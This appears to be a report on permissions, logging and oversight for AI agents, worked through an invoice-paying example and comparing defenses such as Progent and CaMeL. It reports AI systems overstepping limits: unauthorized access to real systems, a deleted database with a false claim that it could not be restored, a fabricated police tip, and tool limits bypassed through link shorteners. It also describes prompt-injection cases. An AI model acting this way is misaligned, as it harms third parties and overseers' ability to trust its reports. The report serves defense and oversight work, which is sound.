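The rule above is easy to write because the company knows how it pays bills. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user hands over a task. The initial permissions must let the agent find out what the task involves while limiting what it does next.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read recent messages and post a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's tasks and the malicious instruction both require more access, and the agent receives both as email text.

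An administrator who grants every permission the agent might need lets the attacker use email forwarding. But if the administrator grants only the permissions named in the original request, the agent cannot post the summary. Neither grant achieves least privilege, because the right permissions depend on what the agent finds in the email.

Open-ended requests are also more dangerous than specific ones. When Ma and colleagues ran fixed injections against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, 87.5% succeeded in tasks where the user left the choice of action to outside content. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more specific requests. "Pay the bills that are due" falls in between because it specifies the action but leaves the agent to find the payees and amounts in documents.

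*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks permission frameworks for agents as the third most important area for work on AI security. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to the paper, which discloses that some of them work for companies that sell related products or services.

### Permissions based on effects

Wei and Xiong propose listing the effects an agent may cause for a particular task, rather than the tools it may use. Each effect has an action (such as "spend" or "disclose"), a resource and, where relevant, a recipient and a size. A grant, issued before the agent starts, contains a set C of permitted effects and conditions such as an expiry time or a required review.

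Each tool also needs an effect contract, a signed description of everything a call to it could cause. If κ(c) is the set of effects listed for a call c, the enforcement point permits the call only if

κ(c) ⊆ C.

It also checks that any required review has taken place, that the proposed recipient is allowed to receive the data, and that the budget covers the amount.

Suppose the grant for the morning's bills contains "spend up to $500" and "settle an existing debt". Paying an ordinary bill has only those effects. The renewal also has the effect "commit the company for a year", which the grant does not contain, so the enforcement point refuses it. A permission to use the payment tool would have allowed both payments, since they use the same tool, vendor and credential.

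This works only if the call shows that the payment renews a contract. If the payment tool's description is too general, it has to list new commitments as a possible effect of every payment. Then κ(c) never fits within C, and the agent cannot pay any bill. Wei and Xiong intend this as a safe default, but a company that wants its bills paid might add "new commitments" to the grant, which would let the renewal through again.

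Their model also distinguishes reversible effects from irreversible ones. A standing grant may cover reading data and making reversible changes. A grant that covers irreversible payments or disclosures needs fresh human approval when the company issues it. The clerk might therefore approve a grant for each morning's bills instead of giving the agent a permanent one.

Wei and Xiong state five assumptions behind their guarantees, each of which could fail at the invoice company.

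| Assumption | What it requires | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority integrity | Grants and contracts arrive signed, through a channel that emails cannot write to | A thief uses the signing key to issue a grant |
| Contract soundness | A call has no effects missing from its contract | After an update, the payment tool also sends vendor details to its supplier |
| Complete mediation | Every effect passes through an enforcement point | An old payment website accepts the agent's login directly |
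| Atomic, available ledger | The ledger checks and reserves money in one step, and payments stop if it fails | Two agents spend the same remaining $500 |
| Label preservation | Restrictions survive each handover between systems | The bank receives "may pay" without "existing debts only" |

Current practice falls far short of complete mediation. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 reachable servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About two in five offered tools without requiring authentication. Contract soundness may be even harder to achieve, because an outside supplier can change what a tool does without telling the company.

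### Two sub-agents and one budget

Giving each agent its own spending limit does not keep their combined spending within the limit for the task. Suppose the clerk allows $500 for a task, and the invoice agent divides the work between two sub-agents, each with permission to spend $500. If each pays a $500 bill, both stay within their own limits, but the task costs $1,000.

Wei and Xiong's remedy is a shared ledger in which agents reserve money before spending it. For a budget B, the ledger keeps

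reserved + spent ≤ B.

When the first sub-agent reserves $500, the whole budget is in use. The second sub-agent's request would bring the total to $1,000, so the ledger rejects it. If the first payment fails, the ledger releases the reservation, and the second sub-agent can try again.

The ledger has to check the balance and record the reservation as a single operation. Otherwise, both sub-agents could find $500 available before either had reserved it. If a payment request to the bank times out and the harness resends it, both requests should carry the same identifying key so that the bank can recognise the duplicate. The ledger counts the money as spent until someone finds out whether the first payment went through.

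Even a shared budget for each task does not limit spending across tasks. Someone who splits a job into ten tasks, each with a new $500 budget, can spend $5,000. Wei and Xiong therefore add a rolling budget for the person or organisation behind the tasks. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in existing systems are limits on combined actions and enforcement while the agent is running.

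### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It separates the model that plans a task from the model that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. For the morning's bills, the program might look like this:

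```python
for email in unread_emails():
    bill = reader.extract(email, ["vendor", "amount", "order"])
    if matches_purchase_order(bill):
        pay(bill.vendor, bill.amount)
```

The planning model writes this program before the system reads any emails. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and fills in the vendor, amount and order number, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from emails, and can check each tool call against the company's policies.

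The reseller's hidden sentence cannot add a renewal to this program, because the planning model never sees it. The sentence could still make the quarantined model return the wrong vendor or amount, so the company also needs the purchase-order check and a policy on payments. CaMeL therefore combines both types of control, shielding the planner from hostile text and limiting what the program may do with the results.

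The separation makes some tasks harder. The planner has to write code for documents it has not seen, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance. The program can follow different branches depending on what an email contains, but no new steps can be added to it. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to a request such as "do everything on Alice's list".

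CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's plan did not change, but the agent included the retrieved text in its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

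### How Progent works

Progent, the system built by Shi and colleagues, adds a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's internal design. Its policies are rules about tool names and arguments. In the example of Alice's email, one rule allows a Slack message only if the recipient is the user. Progent applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try another way to complete the task.

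A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it sees any outside content, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a conventional program for deciding logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. If a malicious email persuades the model to propose a policy that permits forwarding the inbox, the solver will still flag the change.

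*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make errors when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that hostile text in tool results might cause an update to loosen the restrictions. The solver flags updates that loosen the restrictions, but someone still has to review them.

### Measured security and task success

Both systems have been tested on versions of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with injected attacks. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other scenarios. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the latest test of CaMeL, uses newly generated cases.

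| Test | System | Attack success without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Success maintained |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | Progent | 70.3% → 3.9% | Success maintained |
| Ma and colleagues, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 52.4% → 7.7% | Up to 7 points lower across models |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on a separate benchmark |
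| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% success with CaMeL |

The rows can't be used to rank the two systems because they involve different models and attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses, including both systems, and found CaMeL the most effective overall. It also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

Progent's main tests provide limited evidence about its solver, because Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came mostly from the rules that the language model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

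Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on tool calls, so their results measure the effect of separating planning from reading. All the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another, and the version with separate channels stopped them. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. It could still be vulnerable, because these were fixed attacks, and in the Gray Swan competition attacks succeeded against every model tested.

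CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor allowed more attacks than CaMeL (7.5%) but had a task success rate of 90%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a small set of cases, so the exact gap is uncertain. A company might reasonably prefer the filter for work where a successful attack would do little damage. CaMeL's loss of task success may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, compared with 21.6 points for all five.

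### Whether they stop a misaligned action

These tests measure successful injections and completed tasks, but not how often either system stops an agent that oversteps without malicious input. That has to be judged from the systems' designs.

CaMeL would stop the renewal if a routine expiry notice prompted it, because the planner never reads the notice and the program for paying bills has no renewal step. But if the clerk asked the agent to "process the invoices and keep our services running", the planner might include renewals from the start. CaMeL would treat that plan as trusted and carry it out unless a separate policy forbade it. It would also not prevent the quarantined model from accidentally misreading an amount.

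Progent checks the call itself, so it works the same way whether the renewal originated with an attacker or the agent. If the policy allows payments only against purchase orders, Progent blocks the renewal. However, the language model that writes the policy could make the same mistake as the agent and treat renewing useful services as part of processing invoices. Both systems can enforce fixed rules written by the company, which would stop the renewal even if every model involved would have allowed it.

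### Human approval and fatigue

Systems usually ask a person when a rule cannot settle whether an action is acceptable. If the invoice agent pays 200 bills a day and the clerk spends 30 seconds on each, approvals take 100 minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is bad, the clerk will see about one bad request a week. A clerk who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would get very little feedback that anything was wrong.

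Wei and Xiong describe this prompt fatigue as "a security vulnerability" and want developers to report the number of approvals per completed task. They cite research on phone permissions to argue that people stop understanding prompts well before they stop paying attention to them. A clerk may therefore read every request carefully and still approve some that should be refused.

Companies can reduce approval requests by settling routine cases with rules. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and the invoice rule above requires approval only for bills without a purchase order. The review stopped every attack in those tests, but it may not work as well in an office. A clerk mostly wants to get the bills paid, while a person reviewing policies for a security experiment has a reason to look for attacks.

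The wording of the request matters too, because the clerk learns much less from "Allow payment tool?" than from "Commit the company to another year for $400?" Wei and Xiong would also show a less intrusive alternative, which here might be a reminder to review the subscription. The enforcement point should write the request from information it has checked. If the agent writes the request, the reseller's email could lead it to describe the renewal as an overdue bill.

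### Why a second AI agent is a weaker approver

For large payments, a company may require approval from two people, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to release the money. A second AI agent would be cheaper than a person and would not get tired, but two agents are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

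0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

If the second approver misses 60% of the payments that fooled the first, both miss

0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

The 60% is only an illustration, but it is within the range seen in the Gray Swan competition when attacks on its most robust model were reused on others. Even without an attack, two models with similar training may both conclude that a company would want to keep its signing service.

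A second person can use knowledge that is not in the agent's documents. The finance manager may know that the company plans to change its signing service, or may phone the vendor to check an unusual bill. Shajari also notes that employees have professional obligations and a job or reputation to lose. People's errors are not fully independent either, since each approver may assume that the other has checked.

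A second agent can still be useful as an extra filter, especially if it uses a different model and sees only the vendor, amount and purchase order. Progent takes a similar precaution with policy updates. Its language model first decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's result, which might contain an attack. But if a company requires two approvals because a payment could do serious damage, an agent's approval should not count as one of them.

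### Authorization or alignment as the main control

Wei and Xiong want companies to control agents mainly through authorization rather than alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. They prefer authorization because an enforcement point does not depend on the model's reasoning. A payment limit holds even if the model is fooled, mistaken or badly trained, and a company can inspect the limit much more easily than the model. The Replit deletion supports this view. Better training might have made the deletion less likely, but a read-only credential would have prevented it.

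One objection is that an agent can do harm using only permitted actions. Progent's developers accept that their system cannot stop an attacker who persuades an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey by a different team, point out that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. They propose that permission should depend on the current level of trust in the agent as well as the risk of the action:

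safety margin = (trust in its information × trust in its plan) / risk of the action.

The system would allow an action with a high margin, require a person's approval for one in the middle and refuse one with a low margin. An agent that had just read a stranger's email might need approval for a payment it could otherwise make alone. The permission check would therefore depend partly on a judgment about the agent's behaviour. But the company would need a reliable way to score trust, and a model that estimates the scores could be wrong.

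Someone also has to judge the scope of a task, such as whether "process the invoices" includes paying a late fee, correcting a vendor's address or renewing a service. A clerk could write out every permitted effect, but then the agent saves less work. If a language model does it instead, as in Progent, the limits depend partly on how well that model understands what the clerk wants, which is a question of alignment. Even a correct scope leaves room for discretion. Shajari observes that an employee may choose not to do something permitted because it would be inappropriate in the circumstances, and that organisations cannot assume an agent will do the same.

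Wei and Xiong concede much of this in their conclusion, where they write that authorization does not make an agent's behaviour "competent or benign" and that both layers are necessary. How much a company should rely on each depends on the job. If p is the probability that an agent takes a harmful permitted action on a given day, and L is the largest loss its permissions allow that day, then

expected daily loss ≤ p × L.

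Authorization limits how much loss a harmful action can cause, while alignment makes such an action less likely. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, even a 10% chance of a harmful action each day means an expected loss of at most $50 a day. If an agent can delete all of a company's records, the possible loss is so large that a good score on a behaviour test offers little reassurance.

Wei and Xiong's claim is therefore strongest for serious harms that a company can describe in advance, such as deleting live data or paying an unknown account. It is weaker for an agent that answers customers, because permission to send a message covers both helpful and misleading replies. The company can restrict who receives the agent's messages and what discounts it may offer, but it has to rely mainly on the model's training to control what the messages say.

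## Logging and oversight: reconstructing what the agent did

Permission checks leave an agent some discretion, and a company needs to be able to find out afterwards how the agent used it. Suppose the company had not yet started checking for purchase orders, so the invoice agent's $400 renewal of the signing subscription went through. If the finance manager asks why the agent renewed it, the company can answer only from what it was recording before it knew there would be a dispute.

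### What a defender and an investigator need

Someone defending the agent against attack wants a record of everything that could have changed its behaviour, including the emails it opened, notes saved to its memory, edits to its standing instructions, tool updates and attempts to log in to its accounts. Most of these events never lead to a payment, but a failed login still matters to the defender even if the agent works normally afterwards.

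An investigator starts from an agent's action and works back to a person. According to Surapani and colleagues, the investigator has to establish whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which system and within what limits. They also want the person at the start of the chain to be able to contest the result. They find that few documented deployments reliably make actions traceable, limited to what someone delegated and open to challenge.

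They recommend keeping two graphs separate. A delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, here from the clerk to the agent to the payment system. A provenance graph shows where information came from and where it went, which might be from the reseller's email through the agent's context to the payment request. With only the delegation graph, the company can show that the clerk's task led to the payment but not that the email prompted it, and with only the provenance graph, it may find the email but can't establish whose authority the agent used.

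No single system holds all of this evidence. According to OpenAI, records from the access gateway show what the agent attempted and with what authority, records from the machine show the state of the agent's software at the time, and records from the harness often help explain the purpose. Comparing them can also reveal a theft, because a thief who uses the agent's payment token from another computer leaves an entry in the payment system but none in the harness.

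### A record of the disputed payment

A record that serves both the defender and the investigator might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 09:42:17 | Payment system |
| Delegator | Accounts clerk 7 | Authorization server |
| Instruction | "Pay the bills that are due" | Harness |
| Agent | Invoice agent 1, copy 3 | Authorization server |
| Versions | Model of October 2026, standing instructions 14, tools 9 | Harness |
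| Task and authority | Morning bills, approved vendors, up to $500 each | Authorization server |
| Inputs | Expiry notice 881, reseller's email 884, saved note 17 | Harness |
| Action requested | Pay $400 to the signing service, "annual renewal" | Enforcement point |
| Decision | Allowed under payment rule 11, no approval required | Enforcement point |
| Effect | $400 paid, subscription extended by a year | Bank and vendor |

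The finance manager has to consider whether an outsider hijacked the agent, the agent took a misaligned action, or someone at the company gave it a bad instruction, such as "pay the bills and keep our services running". The log fields for the delegator, agent, action, decision and effect could be identical in all three cases, but those for the instruction, versions and inputs can distinguish them.

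| Evidence | Hijacking | Misaligned action | Bad instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Covers bills only | Covers bills only | Covers renewals, perhaps by accident |
| Versions | As approved, unless an intruder changed them | As approved | As approved, though the approved text may contain the mistake |
| Inputs | Include an outsider's instruction to renew | Include only ordinary information | Need not include anything unusual |

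The version numbers matter because someone other than the clerk may have written the bad instruction. If an administrator added "keep our services running" to the standing instructions in version 14, the clerk's request will look sensible, and only a comparison with version 13 will reveal the change.

If the agent read both the genuine notice and the reseller's hidden sentence, the company can rerun the task with a dummy payment system, leaving out one document at a time. If the agent renews the subscription in 17 of 20 runs with the reseller's email and in 2 of 20 without it, the email probably caused the payment. If it renews about as often either way, the agent was probably acting on its own inference. The company needs many runs because a model's output can vary. It needs the full text of the original context and access to the same version of the model, which a supplier may have withdrawn.

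AI developers already investigate incidents in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. To test whether Claude attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the mistaken belief explains only part of the behaviour.

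### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's explanation of why it renewed the subscription may not match the process that led to the payment, though asking for one would be much easier than reconstructing the decision from logs. A language model generates explanations as it does other text, from the material in its context. The agent would probably say that the service was about to lapse, which is plausible whether or not the reseller's email had any effect. If the hidden sentence is still in the context, it can influence the explanation too.

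Agents' reports have also been wrong about simpler matters. Replit's agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the database it had deleted, and in the Gray Swan competition many successful attacks got the agent to leave the harmful action out of its reply. These cases don't show that agents usually hide what they do. Anthropic found that Claude never attempted to conceal evidence in the four security incidents, but it needed transcripts to establish this because Claude's assurance alone would have been weak evidence.

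An agent's account of its actions is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions a note in its memory, the investigator can look up who wrote the note and when. The log should include the account as an output of the agent, separate from the records of what the agent did.

The agent must not be able to alter the other records. OpenAI lists tampering with audit evidence among the failures companies should test for. If the invoice agent's credentials let it edit the log, it could delete the entry for the renewal, either by following a hidden instruction or while tidying up old files. The harness and the payment system should therefore send their entries to a separate store that accepts new records but doesn't let the agent change old ones.

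### How chaining reveals tampering

A separate store protects the log from the agent but not from the store's own administrator. Hash chaining makes changes by anyone easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change at all. If rₙ is the text of record n, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data, each record gets the hash

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∥ rₙ).

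Every hash therefore depends on all the records before it. If someone changes the renewal from $400 to $40, that record's hash and all later hashes no longer match the stored ones.

An administrator who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute every hash from that record onwards. To limit this, the company can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. The administrator can then rewrite at most the last hour of records without being caught, because changing an older record would produce a hash that conflicts with the auditor's copy.

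Chaining cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find one, the company has to compare the log with a record someone else keeps, such as its bank statement. A payment on the statement with no matching entry in the log could mean a stolen token, a broken harness or a route to the bank that bypasses the enforcement point.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system for agents that work across companies. Its signed, hash-chained log records every allowed action and links it to the identity and model that produced it. Before an agent runs, the system also checks the model, one approved tool and a hash of the standing instructions against approved versions, which makes the "versions" field in a record more trustworthy. In the paper's simulation, this check raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% when an attacker had replaced the standing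 instructions, and from 0% to 100% when an attacker had swapped the model.

These results have limits for the invoice case because the check happens only once, when a request first arrives, and agents that the request reaches later go unchecked. Like SPIFFE's check, it also misses instructions hidden in the data the agent reads, so the log would contain a valid entry for a renewal that the reseller's email had caused. A company should also record refused actions. Five refused attempts to renew followed by a successful one suggest that the agent was trying to get around the refusals, while the last entry alone would look like a single mistake.

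### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this content, not that the content is true, that the signer was the key's rightful holder or that the signer understood the consequences.

Non-repudiation means having evidence that stops a party from credibly denying an action. Some systems protect their records with a secret key shared by the sender and the recipient. This shows the recipient that the sender wrote a message, but it cannot convince an outsider, because the recipient could have used the same key to write it. A digital signature avoids this problem as long as only the signer holds the private key.

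Three signatures might be relevant to the renewal. The clerk's signature on the delegation shows that the clerk's key approved a task covering bills of up to $500. The agent's signature on the payment request shows that the request came from the harness, where the agent's key is kept, or from an intruder who could use that key. The bank's signature on a receipt shows that the bank accepted the payment. All three can be valid even if the clerk told the agent to pay bills and never asked for a new contract.

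Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define repudiation for agents as an owner refusing responsibility for what an agent did. Their framework binds each agent's actions to a person through a signed delegation with a time limit, and they describe the result as non-repudiable liability. The binding makes it hard for an owner to deny having authorized the agent. It cannot settle whether a particular action was within the delegation, which is what the clerk and the finance manager disagree about. (How courts treat such logs as evidence belongs with liability.)

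### The privacy cost of storing prompts

To rerun the task, the company needs the text of everything the agent read. This log field best separates hijacking from misalignment, but it is also the most intrusive. For an invoice agent, it includes bank details, vendors' discounts and whatever else people email to the accounts department, such as a supplier's explanation that an invoice is late because of an illness. If the company stores all of it, the log becomes a second copy of the mailbox, which the company may keep for longer and show to more people. Under the asset view, the company then has to protect the log from thieves too.

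OpenAI advises companies to keep references and information about decisions without collecting content indiscriminately. The harness could record the number and hash of the reseller's email and leave the text in the mailbox. If someone later deletes the email, the hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the hidden sentence from the hash. Hashing also hides short entries poorly, since anyone with the hash of a four-digit amount can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match.

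A better arrangement is to encrypt the text, store it apart from the log and require two people to approve opening it. The chain contains only a hash of the encrypted text, so the company can delete the text when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. After that, the company can no longer rerun the task, so it has to choose a retention period that allows for slow attacks. For example, a false note in the agent's memory could have no effect for eleven months, until the subscription is next due.

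Companies may also want an AI agent to read the logs, because there are too many for people to read. OpenAI warns that such a review must not create new risks such as data leakage. The reviewing agent would also read the reseller's hidden sentence, so it should have no tools it could use to obey that sentence.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

If the clerk notices the renewal while the agent is still working, the company has to both stop the agent and revoke its authority. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already underway.

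Suppose the invoice agent has passed a $900 foreign bill to the treasury agent, along with a token that lasts an hour. If the company stops only the invoice agent, the treasury agent can still pay the bill. Revoking only the invoice agent's payment credential prevents it from making new payments, but it can still read the mailbox, email vendors with its other credentials and save notes for later tasks. The company therefore has to stop both agents' work on the task, cancel the tokens at every system that accepts them and then check that the payment system has nothing left in its queue.

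Neither step reverses a payment that has already gone through. If the agent is stopped after it pays a bill but before it marks the bill as paid, the next run may pay it again. The log should therefore record the attempt, the decision and the effect separately, which OpenAI recommends so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from a completed action.

OpenAI also recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem. That might mean revoking the agent's authority to handle renewals while letting it keep paying ordinary bills. This is sensible when the cause is clear, but when nobody yet knows whether the agent misjudged its job or an intruder controls the harness, revoking all of the agent's authority is safer, even though it delays bill payments.

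### Proposals for making agents visible

The records discussed so far belong to one company, but an agent's actions often affect people outside it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which remains the starting point for much of the work on oversight, assesses three measures for this problem. Agent identifiers would show other parties that they were dealing with an AI agent, and could include information about its developer, deployer and permissions. Real-time monitoring would flag problematic behaviour as it happened and might stop it. Activity logs would record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

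Chan and colleagues recognised drawbacks to their proposal. Whoever collects such information learns a great deal about the people using agents, and having a few large companies collect it would increase those companies' power. People can also run agents on their own computers, where no central platform can monitor them. Chan and colleagues suggested that providers of computing power or tools could give some visibility into those agents' activity.

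*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, moved from watching agents to proposing shared systems that would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Remedies could include a common way to report incidents and a way to undo an agent's actions. The invoice company could use both, because its log can show that the renewal was a mistake but gives the signing service no reason to cancel the contract.

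In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that monitoring can identify and prevent some undesired behaviours but has "substantial limitations". Monitoring can cover hardware, prompts, a model's internal computations and its outputs. They found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because models and their uses change quickly. Developers therefore combine safeguards, so that if one fails, another may work.

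### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise.

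These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

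An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside these categories. The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a company running other covered systems might comply without recording enough to tell a hijacking from a misaligned action. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for the false note that sits unused in memory for eleven months.

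### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

A company can keep thorough records and still take months to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models doing things they should not have done on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a page-fetching tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

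In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and described a sighting it had made up. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

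No attacker was involved, which leaves a bad instruction or a misaligned action, and the evidence partly supports both. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". That gap made the tip possible, but nothing in the task required Claude to invent evidence about a murder, and a person with the same instructions would have known not to.

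The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the agent submitted the tip. Anthropic's report gives the task, the instructions and the wording of the tip, so the run had left a detailed record. The police could not use that record during those 81 days because they had no way to know it existed. An agent identifier on the submission would have let them see on the first day that a machine had sent the tip.

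Such records are hard to search because there are so many. For its review of the four security incidents, Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

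It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Some automated review was unavoidable, because a person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 working years. But this meant one Claude model was judging the conduct of others, and it might overlook behaviour that similar training had made seem acceptable.

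Detection during the run would avoid such delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, though, since Haiku was supposed to be on the web. To catch that, a monitor would have had to judge whether a form was sensitive, which is harder than noticing an unexpected connection. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

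### Outside checks on Anthropic's monitoring

People outside Anthropic have had little chance to check its monitoring. Anthropic had assured a member of Congress that the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the first three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. The objection is fair, because testing a claim about what would have happened under different conditions requires the original transcripts. Anthropic has published one transcript from the incidents so that others can build on its analysis.

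In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

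Jurkovic and colleagues based this lightweight review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they assessed the company's description of its monitoring and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews, following Anthropic's announcement of wider access for independent evaluators.

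## How deployed platforms treat agents

Most companies that run an invoice agent will buy its login system, harness and logs from a supplier, so the supplier's design affects what they can stop the agent from doing and what they can reconstruct afterwards. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell identity services, which give an agent a name and credentials that other systems accept. OpenAI sells a service for building and running agents. Coding agents often run as programs on a developer's own computer. The payment system could record the same $400 renewal under the agent's name, the clerk's or somebody else's, depending on which of these the company uses.

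### Six questions for five platforms

Microsoft's agent identities are entries in Entra, a directory that companies use to manage staff logins. Microsoft's *Key concepts* advises against giving an agent an ordinary user account or the type of account Entra provides for conventional software. AWS's *Key features and benefits* and Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describe separate identities for agents on those cloud platforms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that employees build by describing a task and share with colleagues in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) includes the controls for Codex, the company's coding agent.

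| Question | Microsoft agent identities | OpenAI workspace agents | Amazon AgentCore Identity | Google Agent Identity | Codex on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have its own identity? | Yes | Within ChatGPT, but other systems receive a user's or shared account | Yes | Yes | No, it works as the developer |
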